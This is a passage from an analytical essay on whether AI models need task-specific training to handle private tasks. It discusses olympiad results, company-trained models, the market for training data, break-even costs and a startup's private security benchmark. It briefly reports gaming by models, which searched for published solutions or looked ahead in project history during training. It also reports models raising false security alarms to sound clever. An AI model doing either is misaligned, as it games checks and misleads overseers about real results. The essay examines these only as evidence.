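Training on the task itself did much better against GPT-4. The models trained for a single test beat GPT-4 on three of the eight, by between 9 and 26 points. All three tests require labels that follow somebody else's scheme, such as which words in a contract count as the name of an organisation. The best model at finding names used a statistical method that predates language models. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17.2 after training on text from outside finance. GPT-4 scored lower than 82.7 even with 20 examples in the prompt.

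This again looks like the problem of unwritten standards. GPT-4 easily beat the trained models on the calculation tests, which have one right answer that anyone can work out. These results are more than three years old, so they don't show which gaps remain, but they suggest that lasting gaps are more likely on tasks with unwritten standards.

### OpenAI's programming contestant

In 2024 OpenAI prepared a model for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's report, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), compares it with a later model that had no contest-specific strategy. OpenAI trained both models, so it could describe the specialised one in unusual detail.

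The engineers started with o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. They trained it further on hard programming problems and the contest's answer format, and called the result o1-ioi. They also wrote a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The model generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The procedure ran them on test inputs that the model had also written, grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs.

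OpenAI measured each addition on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and rates the contestants:

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of contestants it outperformed |
|---|---:|---:|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, after more training on programming | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98% |
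| Early version of o3, without the procedure | 2,724 | 99.8% |

The extra training added 134 points and the selection procedure another 407, so most of the gain from specialising came from software that people wrote around the model. o3 scored 510 points higher than this specialised system. OpenAI had trained o3 with more reinforcement learning, and the model had developed its own method of checking its work, in which it wrote a slow but simple program for a problem and compared the outputs with those of its fast one.

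At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI was testing its own product after the contest had ended, although the problems appeared after the model's training cut-off and OpenAI searched the training data for them.

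So the general model beat the specialised one within months, without the hand-built procedure. This shows that engineers didn't need to tailor a system to this contest. But the model may still have needed heavy training in programming to reach that level. OpenAI doesn't say how much of o3's extra practice consisted of programming problems, and it was probably a lot.

People who work with weaker models have kept using special methods. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups, a method that closely resembles the procedure o3 had made unnecessary. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) goes further,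 describing models trained specifically for contests using collected problems, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Specialising evidently still helps teams that can't use the strongest general model, perhaps because of cost or because they have to run the model on their own machines.

### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six hard problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and trained on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that they solved four problems for 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had to translate the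 problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, an advanced version of the company's Gemini model solved five problems for 35 points, working in ordinary language within the official limit of four and a half hours. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI's entry, also a reasoning model, got the same score on the same five problems. Because the two years had different problems, the one extra solution is a much smaller difference than working without translators or extra days.

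But this Gemini model was general only in a loose sense. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the company gave it additional reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, provided it with a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and included tips on approaching olympiad questions in its instructions. Some of that preparation was probably close to practice on the task itself.

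Two months after the mathematics result, another advanced version of Gemini reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest, according to Lin and Cheng (2025) in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. Versions of Gemini had now done well in both subjects, whereas AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had each covered only part of mathematics. But Google may also have prepared this version specially for programming, so the result doesn't prove that skill at one contest carried over to the other.

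### How general the general models were

Someone who thinks the insurer's task needs special training could object that these cases only show one kind of domain training beating another, because the winning models had also been trained on the relevant subjects. Developers train their models heavily on mathematics and code because answers are easy to check and customers pay for the results. The argument is less certain for finance, but the public web is full of company filings and market news, and GPT-4 was presumably trained on a great deal of it.

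The objection is largely right about the olympiad, which makes that the weakest of the three cases. It is partly right about programming too, but there o3 did better than a system that OpenAI had tuned for one particular contest. If broad training in a field can beat preparation for a specific task, then a model's failure today doesn't mean that it must be trained on the insurer's 300 cases. It may still need training in programming and in following written rules.

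Mertens and colleagues' results are harder to explain by training on specific fields. Their job families include farming, food preparation and the upkeep of buildings and grounds, and developers were unlikely to be targeting groundskeepers' paperwork in 2024. Models improved in these fields about as much as in others, probably because they had become better at reading instructions, reasoning and writing. Developers do train those skills directly, but the skills are useful in many fields.

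The objection matters less for private tasks that are close to a field developers already train models on. The insurer's task is close to programming, the field that developers work on hardest, so training for programming could help with it even though nobody designed that training for insurance. Patel's biologist is less likely to benefit, because developers have less reason to train models to tell immune cells from specks on a slide. None of the trends above covers a similar task.

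### Companies that trained their own models

In the cases so far, a general model ended up ahead. But in 2026 at least two software companies claimed that models trained on their own data or for their own product had matched or beaten the leading general models. Both companies sell the products concerned and produced most of the figures themselves.

Intercom makes customer service software, including an automated agent called Fin. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Fin was resolving an average of 51% of customers' issues using Claude, a general model. In 2026 Intercom replaced the general model that wrote Fin's answers with its own, Fin Apex 1.0. According to Intercom's figures, reported by VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of issues without passing them to a person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%.

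Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* credits the company's private data, described as billions of data points from customers' conversations with human or automated agents. The company says the resolution rate at one large customer, a games company, rose from 68% to 75% overnight. It also says Apex is faster and much cheaper than general models, which may matter more than two extra points to a business handling nearly two million issues a week.

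If the figures are right, training on private data gave Intercom a 2-point advantage over the best general models of the time. Fin had already improved by about 20 points while it still ran on general models. Some of that improvement came from Intercom's work on its search and other software, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Even so, most of Fin's improvement apparently happened before Intercom trained its own answering model.

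Tunguz, an investor, predicted at the launch that leads of this kind would erode as general models improved. Intercom has since released Apex 2.0, which Fin's product page describes as a stronger base model with new post-training data. The company reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than with Apex 1.0 but doesn't compare Apex 2.0 with any outside model. It does claim that a companion model, which handles requests with several steps, achieves 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5.

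By Intercom's own account, its lead has lasted and may have grown on complicated requests, but no independent test confirms this. To keep the lead, the company had to move to a better base model and train again. In this case, private training seems to add to the gains from general progress, and a company that stopped renewing that training would probably fall behind.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, developed its model Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Decoder reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, and that 85% of the total computing budget went to the additional training. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench, the company's own test, up from 52.2% for Composer 2.

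Composer led the general models at their default settings in Cursor, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2%. At their highest settings they scored 64.8% and 64.3%, and Composer lost its lead even though this test should have suited it best. On several independent coding tests, Composer came third behind both models, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

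Composer's advantage is its price. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave Opus 4.7 a score of 66 on its index of coding agents, at $4.10 per task, and GPT-5.5 a score of 65, at $4.82. Composer 2.5 scored a little lower, but above 60, and its standard version cost $0.07 per task. Cursor's training reduced the cost of success by a factor of about 60, but it didn't enable Composer to do anything that general models couldn't.

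Older examples are less useful than they look. *The Case for Specialized AI*, from the investment firm Contrary, cites a survey in which, 97% of the time, lawyers preferred answers from the legal AI company Harvey to those from GPT-4 (Chen and Burch, 2026). But OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so we can learn very little from the survey about whether a law firm today would gain from special training.

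Companies also have little reason to announce that the next general release beat a model they spent a year training, so successful company-trained models are probably over-represented among the cases outsiders hear about. The public tests on which general models caught up are biased in the other direction, because they cover the kinds of problem that developers find easiest to train for.

Intercom and Cursor both work on common tasks, not niche ones. Thousands of businesses answer customers' questions and millions of people write code, so both companies had plenty of training data and a large market to pay for the training. The insurer has 300 past cases, and its only customer is itself. It could fine-tune an open model on those cases and might well do better than the general models for a time, but it would have to repeat the work whenever a better base model came out, and check each time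 whether the new model could already do the job with the manual alone.

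## Whether private tasks stay out of the training data

Developers now spend heavily on getting specialist work into their training data, and some of what they buy was private until recently. This casts some doubt on the argument's last premise, which looks like the safest of the four because the insurer's 300 cases have never left the company.

### How developers obtain specialist work

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 firms that build RL environments for developers. The simplest product, a copy of a website, costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complicated program such as Slack can cost about $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

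A developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. Without exclusivity, the supplier can resell the environment at almost no extra cost, as ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* points out. One supplier, Micro1, has a gross margin of 80–90% on the data it sells to several customers, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a TechCrunch report. Suppliers therefore do best with tasks that many developers want, which excludes tasks in a rule language used by one insurer.

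Developers also pay for experts' time. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes the work of Dr Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She now questions models about situations from her own practice and grades their answers against a rubric, a list of marking criteria that she and other doctors wrote. She works through Mercor, which has contracts with experts in fields from law to wine and pays some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

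Hiring experts brings professional judgement into training without using anybody's files. A claims specialist could do what Chiao does and teach a model how insurers usually reason about exclusions, though her contract would presumably stop her from teaching it her employer's own wording.

Some contractors do hand over files. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI and its supplier Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, along with the request that prompted it. The article describes the purpose as training and evaluation, but the internal document it quotes mentions only measuring how well models do the tasks. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential details first. Lawyers warned that contractors may misjudge what is confidential, so parts of a private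 task could reach a developer without the company knowing. But if a contractor does remove the policy codes and in-house syntax from the insurer's case, only an ordinary claims problem remains, and training on it would be domain training.

The newest source is the archives of companies that have closed. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up startups, also sells their messages, emails and code for $10,000 to $100,000 per company, as Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*. It had handled more than 150 such deals by October, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). In August Google won the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines with a bid of $10 million. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a court filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million items from Microsoft Teams and 30 million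 lines of code, which puts Google's bid at well under a cent per message.

Owners of working companies can refuse to sell their records. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of the startup Warmly eight days after Warmly announced that HubSpot would buy it, and the founder declined, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). An insurer can also keep its files private for as long as it stays solvent. Employees have much less say than owners do, though Spirit's flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds to the sale of the airline's data.

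Before a developer can train a model on the tasks in an archive it has bought, somebody has to turn old emails into tasks with a starting point, a goal and a grader. No company has published a test comparing training on real archives with the alternatives, so nobody outside the developers knows how much the archives help. Nick Heiner, who leads the work on simulated workplaces at Surge AI, told *MIT Technology Review* that one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, emails and calendars combined if the conversations have variety and depth. A developer that shares this view wants a good sample of office life and has no reason to collect every company's records.

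### When a customer does the training

A company can also train a model on its own data without letting anyone use the data to train a general model. Kourabi and Patel describe small firms, such as RunRL and Applied Compute, that do reinforcement learning for customers, often on the open Qwen models because these are cheap to train and run. OpenAI offers a similar service for its own models. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought that service unstable and too expensive for most customers, and said that young competitors charged about a fifth as much. It may have improved since.

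If only the insurer uses the copy with the trained weights, the premise about general training still holds, but it doesn't help the insurer decide whether to wait or act.

### What it would take to pay for the insurer's task

Even if the insurer were willing to give its files away, a developer would have to decide whether training its general model on them was worth the money.

At a mid-range price of $1,000 per task for writing and Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task for computing, 300 tasks would cost $1.02 million. A simulated copy of the insurer's claims system might add $20,000, the price of a simple website copy, bringing the total to $1.04 million.

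The benefits need invented numbers. Say the insurer handles 1,000 requests a year and each takes $100 of staff time. Training raises the model's success rate from 12% (6 passes in 50) to 90% (45 in 50), so the model handles 780 more requests a year and saves $78,000. The developer manages to charge a quarter of that saving, and the training remains useful for two years. Its revenue is then $39,000, or less than 4% of the cost. In general:

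customers needed = cost of training ÷ (yearly saving per customer × developer's share × years of use)

Here the developer would need 27 customers with the same language, and there is only one.

Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the model's score would have stayed at 12% without training. If the insurer's task followed the average curve for METR's software tasks, with time horizons doubling every seven months, general progress would raise the score from 6 passes out of 50 to about 26 over those two years, so training would add less. Training would add even less if the insurer had already fixed its prompt, tests and tools, since those fixes left only 7 failures out of 50 in the earlier invented example.

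| What happens without the training | Extra requests solved per year because of it | Developer's revenue over two years | Customers needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The score stays at 6 in 50 | 780 | $39,000 | 27 |
| General progress raises it steadily to 26 in 50 | about 580 | $29,000 | 36 |
| The insurer fixes all but 7 failures itself | 140 | $7,000 | 149 |

If 300 spreadsheet tasks cost the same $1.04 million and benefit a million customers, each customer has to bring in only 52 cents a year. But a task can be worth training on even if only one customer needs it. An insurer with a million requests a year in its private language would bring the developer $39 million on the assumptions in the table's first row. So developers are likely to leave out tasks with a small total value, whether because few people do them or because they come up rarely.

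A developer may leave out a private task even if training on it would break even. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the hard part of expanding was managing the people who write tasks and checking their work. A developer with a limited number of good managers will assign them to the tasks that return the most, and one insurer's rules would be a low priority.

The calculation looks better for the insurer, since it keeps the whole saving. It already has 300 requests with approved code, so turning each into a task might take only $50 of checking. The computing should also cost much less. If a model makes 64 attempts at each task in each of five passes, Mechanize's $2,400 per task comes to $7.50 an attempt, a price better suited to a long software job than to a page of code. At 10 cents an attempt on a small open model, the computing for all 300 tasks would cost $9,600. With the checking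 and $20,000 for an engineer to set everything up, the total is about $45,000.

If training would save $78,000 a year, the insurer recovers the $45,000 cost in about seven months. If it has already fixed everything except the last 7 failures, training saves at most $14,000 a year and recovering the cost takes more than three years, by which time a better general model will probably have come out. The small model might also never reach 90%. An insurer that trains first and improves its prompts later could therefore spend $45,000 to fix failures caused mostly by a missing appendix.

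### Patel's inference from developers' spending

Dwarkesh Patel reads developers' purchases as evidence about what they believe. His argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* goes roughly like this:

1. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. A model that learned as people do would pick up Excel when a job required it.
2. If such models were close, it would be pointless to pay for Excel practice beforehand.
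3. Developers are paying for a great deal of such practice.
4. So developers must expect their models to go on generalising poorly and learning little on the job.

If developers do expect that other training won't give models the ability to do a niche task, their view is some evidence for it, because they can see how well their own training transfers and outsiders can't. But it wouldn't show whether any given task stays out of the training data.

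Training environments can be worth buying even if human-like learners are close. A $20,000 copy of a website could earn back its price in days if it improves a popular browsing agent. A developer sure of having a human-like learner in two years would still buy it, since its competitors will be selling browsing agents in the meantime. ChinaTalk observes that environments lose value as models improve, so suppliers try to sell them to as many customers as they can before that happens. Buyers in such a market can know that they are paying for a temporary advantage.

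Patel anticipates part of this and replies that shared skills may be worth training in once, but most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. That is a fair point about jobs, but it weakens the inference from spending, because the products that developers are known to buy are mostly copies of widely used software, such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. Buying them would make sense whether or not the developer expected its models to learn an insurer's private language unaided.

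He also answers people who think that developers only need to automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then work out how to make models learn. Automating AI research doesn't require a model that makes good slides, he says, so developers must have some other reason for the purchases. He is surely right about the slides, but the other reason could simply be revenue.

Another reply is that developers don't much care whether a model learns Salesforce, and want practice varied enough to produce general ability, as Amodei said of Anthropic. Kourabi and Patel give this some support, reporting that developers want more variety as well as more tasks, and that spending has picked up on fields such as photography and music. But suppliers also advertise tasks aimed at particular weaknesses. Scale's sales page, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, promises that each dataset addresses a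 specific, measurable weakness, using cases where the best models still fail. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale's work on environments, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that there is some generalisation but that "there are fundamental limitations". He also sees developers' models diverging as one concentrates on coding and another on business software. The choice of field would matter less if any varied set of tasks gave much the same general ability. However, Rane's employer sells these tasks, and a customer who expected strong generalisation would buy fewer of them.

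A third reply is that spending on hand-made data is too small to reveal much. Some AI researchers doubt that such data drives most progress, because developers spend far more on researchers and computing for experiments, AI systems increasingly help to make the data, and models have kept improving at mathematics and computer security, apparently without many specialists labelling examples. One of these researchers estimates that capping each developer's spending on hand-made data at around $100 million a year would slow progress by less than 25%.

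The amounts are uncertain. For environments, the usual figure is the more than $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending much lower, at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Expert labour costs more. Inc. Russia gives annualised revenue of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, before they pay their experts. These sums are small compared with spending on computing, on which OpenAI alone was projected to spend about $19 billion for research and development in 2026.

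Good tasks can be indispensable even if they take up a small share of the budget. Barber and Denain point out that without them, much of the computing that developers use for reinforcement learning would be wasted. The 25% estimate also concerns payments to people, so a developer under such a cap could have its models write the tasks and do just as much training on specific skills as before. The estimate is one person's judgement, with no experiment behind it, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that broad ability arrives without such training.

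### Who would build the remaining tasks

One forecast is that models will improve over the next few years mainly through training on particular skills, and that developers will be able to make a model good at any skill somebody names but not at every skill. The break-even calculation supports this. A developer determined to pass the insurer's 50 requests probably could, but it has no reason to choose that task over the many others of the same size. So someone who reports a failure and sees it fixed in the next release has learned little about the failures nobody reported.

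Others think that if models stay bad at generalising, a large part of the economy could turn into labelling. People would solve each new or very niche problem once, and AI systems would reuse the solution almost for free. Mercor's plans partly fit this view. According to 茄子, it told investors that it expects AI startups and large companies to bring it more revenue than model developers do by 2028. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that it is now selling training and evaluation to businesses of all kinds. The revenue forecast, though, reflects the hopes of a company that was raising money. The labelling forecast also works best for problems that many people share. The insurer's staff could label their own cases, but nobody else would reuse the result, so the saving would have to come from repeat cases at the insurer itself.

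Critics of the labelling forecast object to its assumption that generalisation will stay broken until somebody fixes it. They say models have been gradually getting better at generalising, and if so, each new problem should need gradually less labelling.

AI systems could also build the training tasks themselves, as they already do to a considerable extent in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe how this works for *SWE-rebench*, a public collection of programming tasks. The process starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and keeps those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. Software then runs the tests before and after the fix, and keeps the task only if at least one test failed before, all the failed tests pass afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing that worked. Fewer than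 one in twenty of the changes become tasks, but that still yields 21,336. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. When real fixes run out, a model can put bugs into working code and practise removing them.

How far this spreads beyond programming depends on whether a system can set good exercises in a field it doesn't yet understand. Optimists argue that it needs only enough knowledge to pose a problem and check the answer, which is often less than it needs to solve the problem. Each round of practice would then teach it enough to set harder problems. Sceptics reply that somebody still has to know the field well enough to notice when a model is scoring highly for the wrong reason. Barber and Denain's interviewees spent much of their effort on detecting this, and mentioned models that searched for a published solution or looked ahead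 in a project's history to find the fix.

The insurer's language is a fairly good candidate for generating tasks automatically, if the insurer lets a model run code in it. The model could take one of the 300 past cases and change a 30-day limit to 60 days in both the request and the approved code, which would produce a new task with a known answer. Inventing a new kind of request would be harder, because running the code shows what it does, not whether the claims department would agree with it. Cheaper task writing alone would not change the developer's decision either. If the cost of writing a task fell from $1,000 to $10, the total would fall only from $1.04 million to $743,000, because most of it is computing, and the developer would still need 20 customers, down from 27.

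### Learning on the job

Continual learning, the technical name for learning on the job, means that a model keeps improving from its own work after its developer releases it. If models could do this well, much of the disagreement about the insurer would be only about terminology.

Suppose a model works at the insurer for a week and a specialist corrects it ten times. The model might save the corrections in a file and read them before each new request. This is in-context learning, because the model's weights haven't changed. The agents in *GDPevo* gained 5 to 16 points in much this way from five solved tasks. Or the system might use the ten corrections to adjust the model's weights overnight. That is task-specific training by the definition used so far, and whoever said the model would need it was right. But nobody has built an environment, written a grader or sent 300 cases to a developer.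 The model could learn from ten examples only because it had become a better learner in general.

With such a model, it is more useful to ask how many examples and hours of staff time it needs than whether it needs training. Needing three hundred cases and a $45,000 project is a reason to hesitate. Ten corrections at 15 minutes each take two and a half hours, which is less time than most new colleagues need.

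Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. In December 2025 he predicted that developers would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, and that it would be real but partial progress. He compares it to in-context learning, which was already impressive in GPT-3 and has kept improving since. If he's right, the amount of training models need on private tasks will fall gradually, probably sooner for tasks like the insurer's, where running the code exposes many mistakes immediately, than for the biologist's slides.

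Continual learning could also bring private data into general training. Patel passes on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that many copies of a model might do different jobs, and the developer would then train a shared model on what they had all learned. Private work would reach the general model through ordinary use, without anyone selling data or a contractor uploading files. Something similar already happens on a small scale, since Cursor can build training tasks from the way its users work. If an insurer's staff corrected a model that learned this way every day, they would be supplying its training data, and the insurer's contract would determine whether its rules ended up in the model that its competitors use.

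## A private security test that stalled in 2025 and moved by 2026

ZeroPath, a startup whose software looks for security flaws in other companies' code, compares new models on a private test. *On Recent AI Model Progress* (Valentine, 2025), written by one of the company's founders, reported that the models released after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had barely improved on this test, although scores on public tests kept rising. For a while, this looked like good evidence that general progress does little for private tasks. ZeroPath's experience later changed completely, and it is still unclear why.

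### What the test demanded

Valentine thought the public security tests missed the hard parts of the job. Some test a model on an isolated block of code. Others are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a description of the problem and has to retrieve hidden text, often from an application with fewer than 1,000 lines of code.

ZeroPath needs a model to navigate a real codebase too large to fit in a prompt, infer what the application should protect and from whom, and understand the code well enough to notice where that protection fails. Valentine considered this a good check on whether models were improving outside narrow software engineering.

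In the summer of 2024, ZeroPath switched parts of its service from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its scores jumped immediately. The new model also rated the severity of flaws more accurately and seemed to infer what the team wanted even from incomplete prompts. The next version, informally known as Claude 3.6, brought a minor improvement, and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. No other model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the scores or to the developers' success in finding new bugs. ZeroPath's product kept improving, but Valentine credited ordinary engineering. Founders of startups in other industries told him they had seen much the same.

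Valentine published no scores, and he didn't say how many cases the test has, what code they come from or how ZeroPath marks the answers. Outsiders can't tell whether the scores stuck at 30% or at 90%, or how small an improvement the test could detect. If it had 50 cases and a model passed 30 of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, enough to hide a real gain of 10 points. But Valentine had little reason to invent the result, because he was nervous that publishing it might reflect badly on his team.

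### Explanations offered in 2025

Valentine later reposted the essay on a discussion forum, where it went viral, as Romero notes in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (2025). Several readers suspected that ZeroPath's harness was skewing the results. If the company had tuned its prompts and tools to an older model, they would make that model look better and hold back its successors. One reader pointed out that METR had needed a substantially different harness to get the best results from OpenAI's o-series, the reasoning models that had disappointed Valentine. An engineer who did similar security work had seen the same pattern of results, but admitted that their team hadn't yet seriously adapted its prompts to the o-series.

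This explanation is less convincing for Claude 3.7, which came from the same family as the model that had done so well. But the developer of a coding agent suggested why even Claude 3.7 might do worse than expected. Much of its gain on public coding tests came from using tools to find the relevant parts of a codebase. When the developer's software selected the code instead, Claude 3.7 was only somewhat better than earlier models. A harness that does the searching itself would hide most of that gain.

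Later models may also have had little room to improve on the test. Valentine wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started to saturate it, meaning that scores were approaching the maximum. However, saturation wouldn't explain why ZeroPath's developers also found it no easier to discover new bugs, since that work has no maximum score. In the discussion, Valentine added that the models' performance had levelled off below that of human professionals.

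A member of OpenAI's evaluation staff thought the recent gains were real but narrow. This person found the evidence for large improvements in mathematics and tightly defined programming overwhelming, but the public evidence for broader, less defined work weaker. Another reader noted that ZeroPath's tasks would probably take a professional much longer than an hour, and that METR's measurements implied the models of the time would do badly on tasks that long.

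Somebody else suggested that developers had invested less in security than in programming because security work was less attractive commercially and governments might worry about criminals misusing better models. They said most of the past year's progress had come from post-training, which is often specific to a field, so a field that developers neglected would fall behind. OpenAI's later statements fit this guess, at least for OpenAI.

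Valentine suspected that contamination explained part of the gap. Developers have a strong incentive to report high scores, and nearly all the public tests they cite have published questions. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company takes leaks seriously and has several defences against them, though papers and blog posts sometimes reproduce test questions without labelling them. The employee also thought that developers, including Google DeepMind, probably did tune their models too closely to well-known tests. Even if nobody cheated, such tuning would also raise public scores without helping ZeroPath.

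Another reader answered the charge of contamination with results from Kagi, a subscription search engine that tests models on questions it says it has never put online. Its February 2025 ranking was similar to the public ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53%, compared with 44% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Valentine called 3.6. GPT-4.5 led with 69%. Models that had improved only by memorising public answers shouldn't have improved on Kagi's questions. Kagi reveals the questions to developers when it runs the test through their services, but it doesn't send the answers.

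Most of the scores fit a set of 62 questions, so the step from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 amounts to about six more correct answers, a small number on which to base a claim about general progress. Kagi's questions are also short puzzles, such as working out which square the black king occupies from a line of chess notation. The reader who cited the results accepted that they show improvement only on self-contained questions, and other readers pointed out that this was Valentine's complaint. GPT-4o scored 48% on Kagi's test, higher than Claude 3.6, whereas ZeroPath's results had jumped when it replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kagi's results are therefore evidence against contamination as the whole explanation, but they provide little evidence about how well models review a large codebase.

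Another of Valentine's explanations concerns how models report what they find. ZeroPath's prompts told models that security engineers are overworked and want to hear only about flaws that affect a live service, but the models followed this only some of the time and kept describing harmless code as dangerous. Valentine thought that training had taught them to sound clever in conversation, where pointing out a possible problem sounds more clever than saying the code looks fine. If he was right, a model could get better at understanding code without becoming more useful to ZeroPath, because the company's staff would still have to sort through the false alarms.

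### A different answer later

Someone later asked Valentine whether his experience had changed since the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The person who replied, almost certainly Valentine since the answer describes his company's work, wrote "Completely different" and called the vulnerabilities that "we're finding" with the most recent Codex models "crazy". Codex is OpenAI's line of models and tools for programming.

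Its date matters more because it determines which models the reply could refer to. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*), so the question can't be earlier than that. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within the previous week. If Valentine answered that winter, he was probably describing that model or its immediate successor. An answer from February 2026 or later could also refer to GPT-5.3-Codex, whose training differed in a way that bears directly on the dispute.

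The reply is also about flaws found in actual work and doesn't mention the private test. It gives no numbers, so we can't tell from it how far the scores rose or when they began to rise. ZeroPath had also kept improving its own software, which may explain some of the new findings. But Valentine had earlier been careful to separate his engineers' contribution from the models', and this time he credited the models.

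Other people noticed a change at about the same time. Willison (2026), writing on 4 January, called GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 an inflection point, where modest improvements suddenly made many harder programming problems solvable. A commenter in the cryptocurrency business reported a wave of large rewards for newly discovered flaws, which several auditors attributed to better models. These reports, like Valentine's, are impressions rather than measurements.

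Models also seem to need a specialised harness less than they did. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of early tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws without special tools or prompts, even in code that automated testing had covered for years. Nicholas Carlini, who works on security at Anthropic, told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that people who tried hard could already get earlier models to find bugs, but that more recently "you don't really have to try very hard".

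His remark fits two of the explanations from 2025. Earlier models apparently had some ability that a poor harness would have hidden, as ZeroPath's critics suspected. But later models showed that ability with less help, so the models had also changed.

### OpenAI's direct training

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 5 February 2026) described the model as the company's first to be "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". This supports the reader who had guessed that security was getting little attention, because it implies that none of the OpenAI models that disappointed Valentine in 2025 had received such training.

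It isn't obvious from OpenAI's published scores that direct training ended the stall. The table compares GPT-5.3-Codex with its predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capture-the-flag security challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at the command line) | 64.0% | 77.3% | 13.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 26.5 |
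| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming) | 76.0% | 81.4% | 5.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing and extending software) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.4 |

The security score rose by less than the scores for command-line work and computer use. This may suggest that direct training did not drive the progress in security, but the score comes from capture-the-flag challenges, which Valentine considered a poor guide to ZeroPath's work. Direct training may have helped much more with reviewing large codebases than with these challenges, though OpenAI published no comparison that would show this.

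OpenAI had also thought an earlier model, GPT-5, good enough for security work. *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that runs on GPT-5 and looks for flaws in code. GPT-5 came out before the company says it trained any model directly for that purpose. The announcement doesn't show how well the agent would have done on ZeroPath's test. But the announcement and the general improvement in programming before February make it plausible that ZeroPath's results began to improve without direct training, and that direct training then added to the gain.

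### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

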